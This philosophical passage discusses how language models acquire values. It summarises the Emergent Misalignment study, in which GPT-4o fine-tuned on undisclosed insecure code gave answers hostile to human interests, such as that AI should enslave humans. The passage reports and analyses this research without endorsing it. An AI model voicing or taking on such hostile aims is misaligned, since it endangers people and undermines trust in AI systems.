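A present-day language model is a program that learns to produce text from a huge collection of human writing. Whatever values it has come from that writing and from later training, in which its developers reinforce some kinds of answer over others, rather than from a written list. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) notes that such collections express a great diversity of human goals, whereas agents are usually pictured with one overriding goal. Further training can have broad effects. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley,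 Tan and colleagues trained OpenAI's model GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answers a request for computer code with insecure code and doesn't mention the flaws. When they then asked it a selected set of questions about other things, it gave answers hostile to human interests about a fifth of the time, for instance that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave none. Training on the same sort of code didn't have this effect when the requests explained that it was for a class on computer security. The answers don't prove that the model had come to care about anything, and *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* similarly warns that a model's behaviour in a test doesn't establish that it has a corresponding goal. Even if the model's values did change, the researchers changed them from outside. The model never compared its old values with the new ones and agreed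 to the exchange, as the paperclip maker did with its programmers, and it didn't revise them because it had come to understand the world better, as Totschnig's agent would. The experiment therefore supports the claim that training can change an agent's values, but doesn't show whether the agent would have chosen the change.
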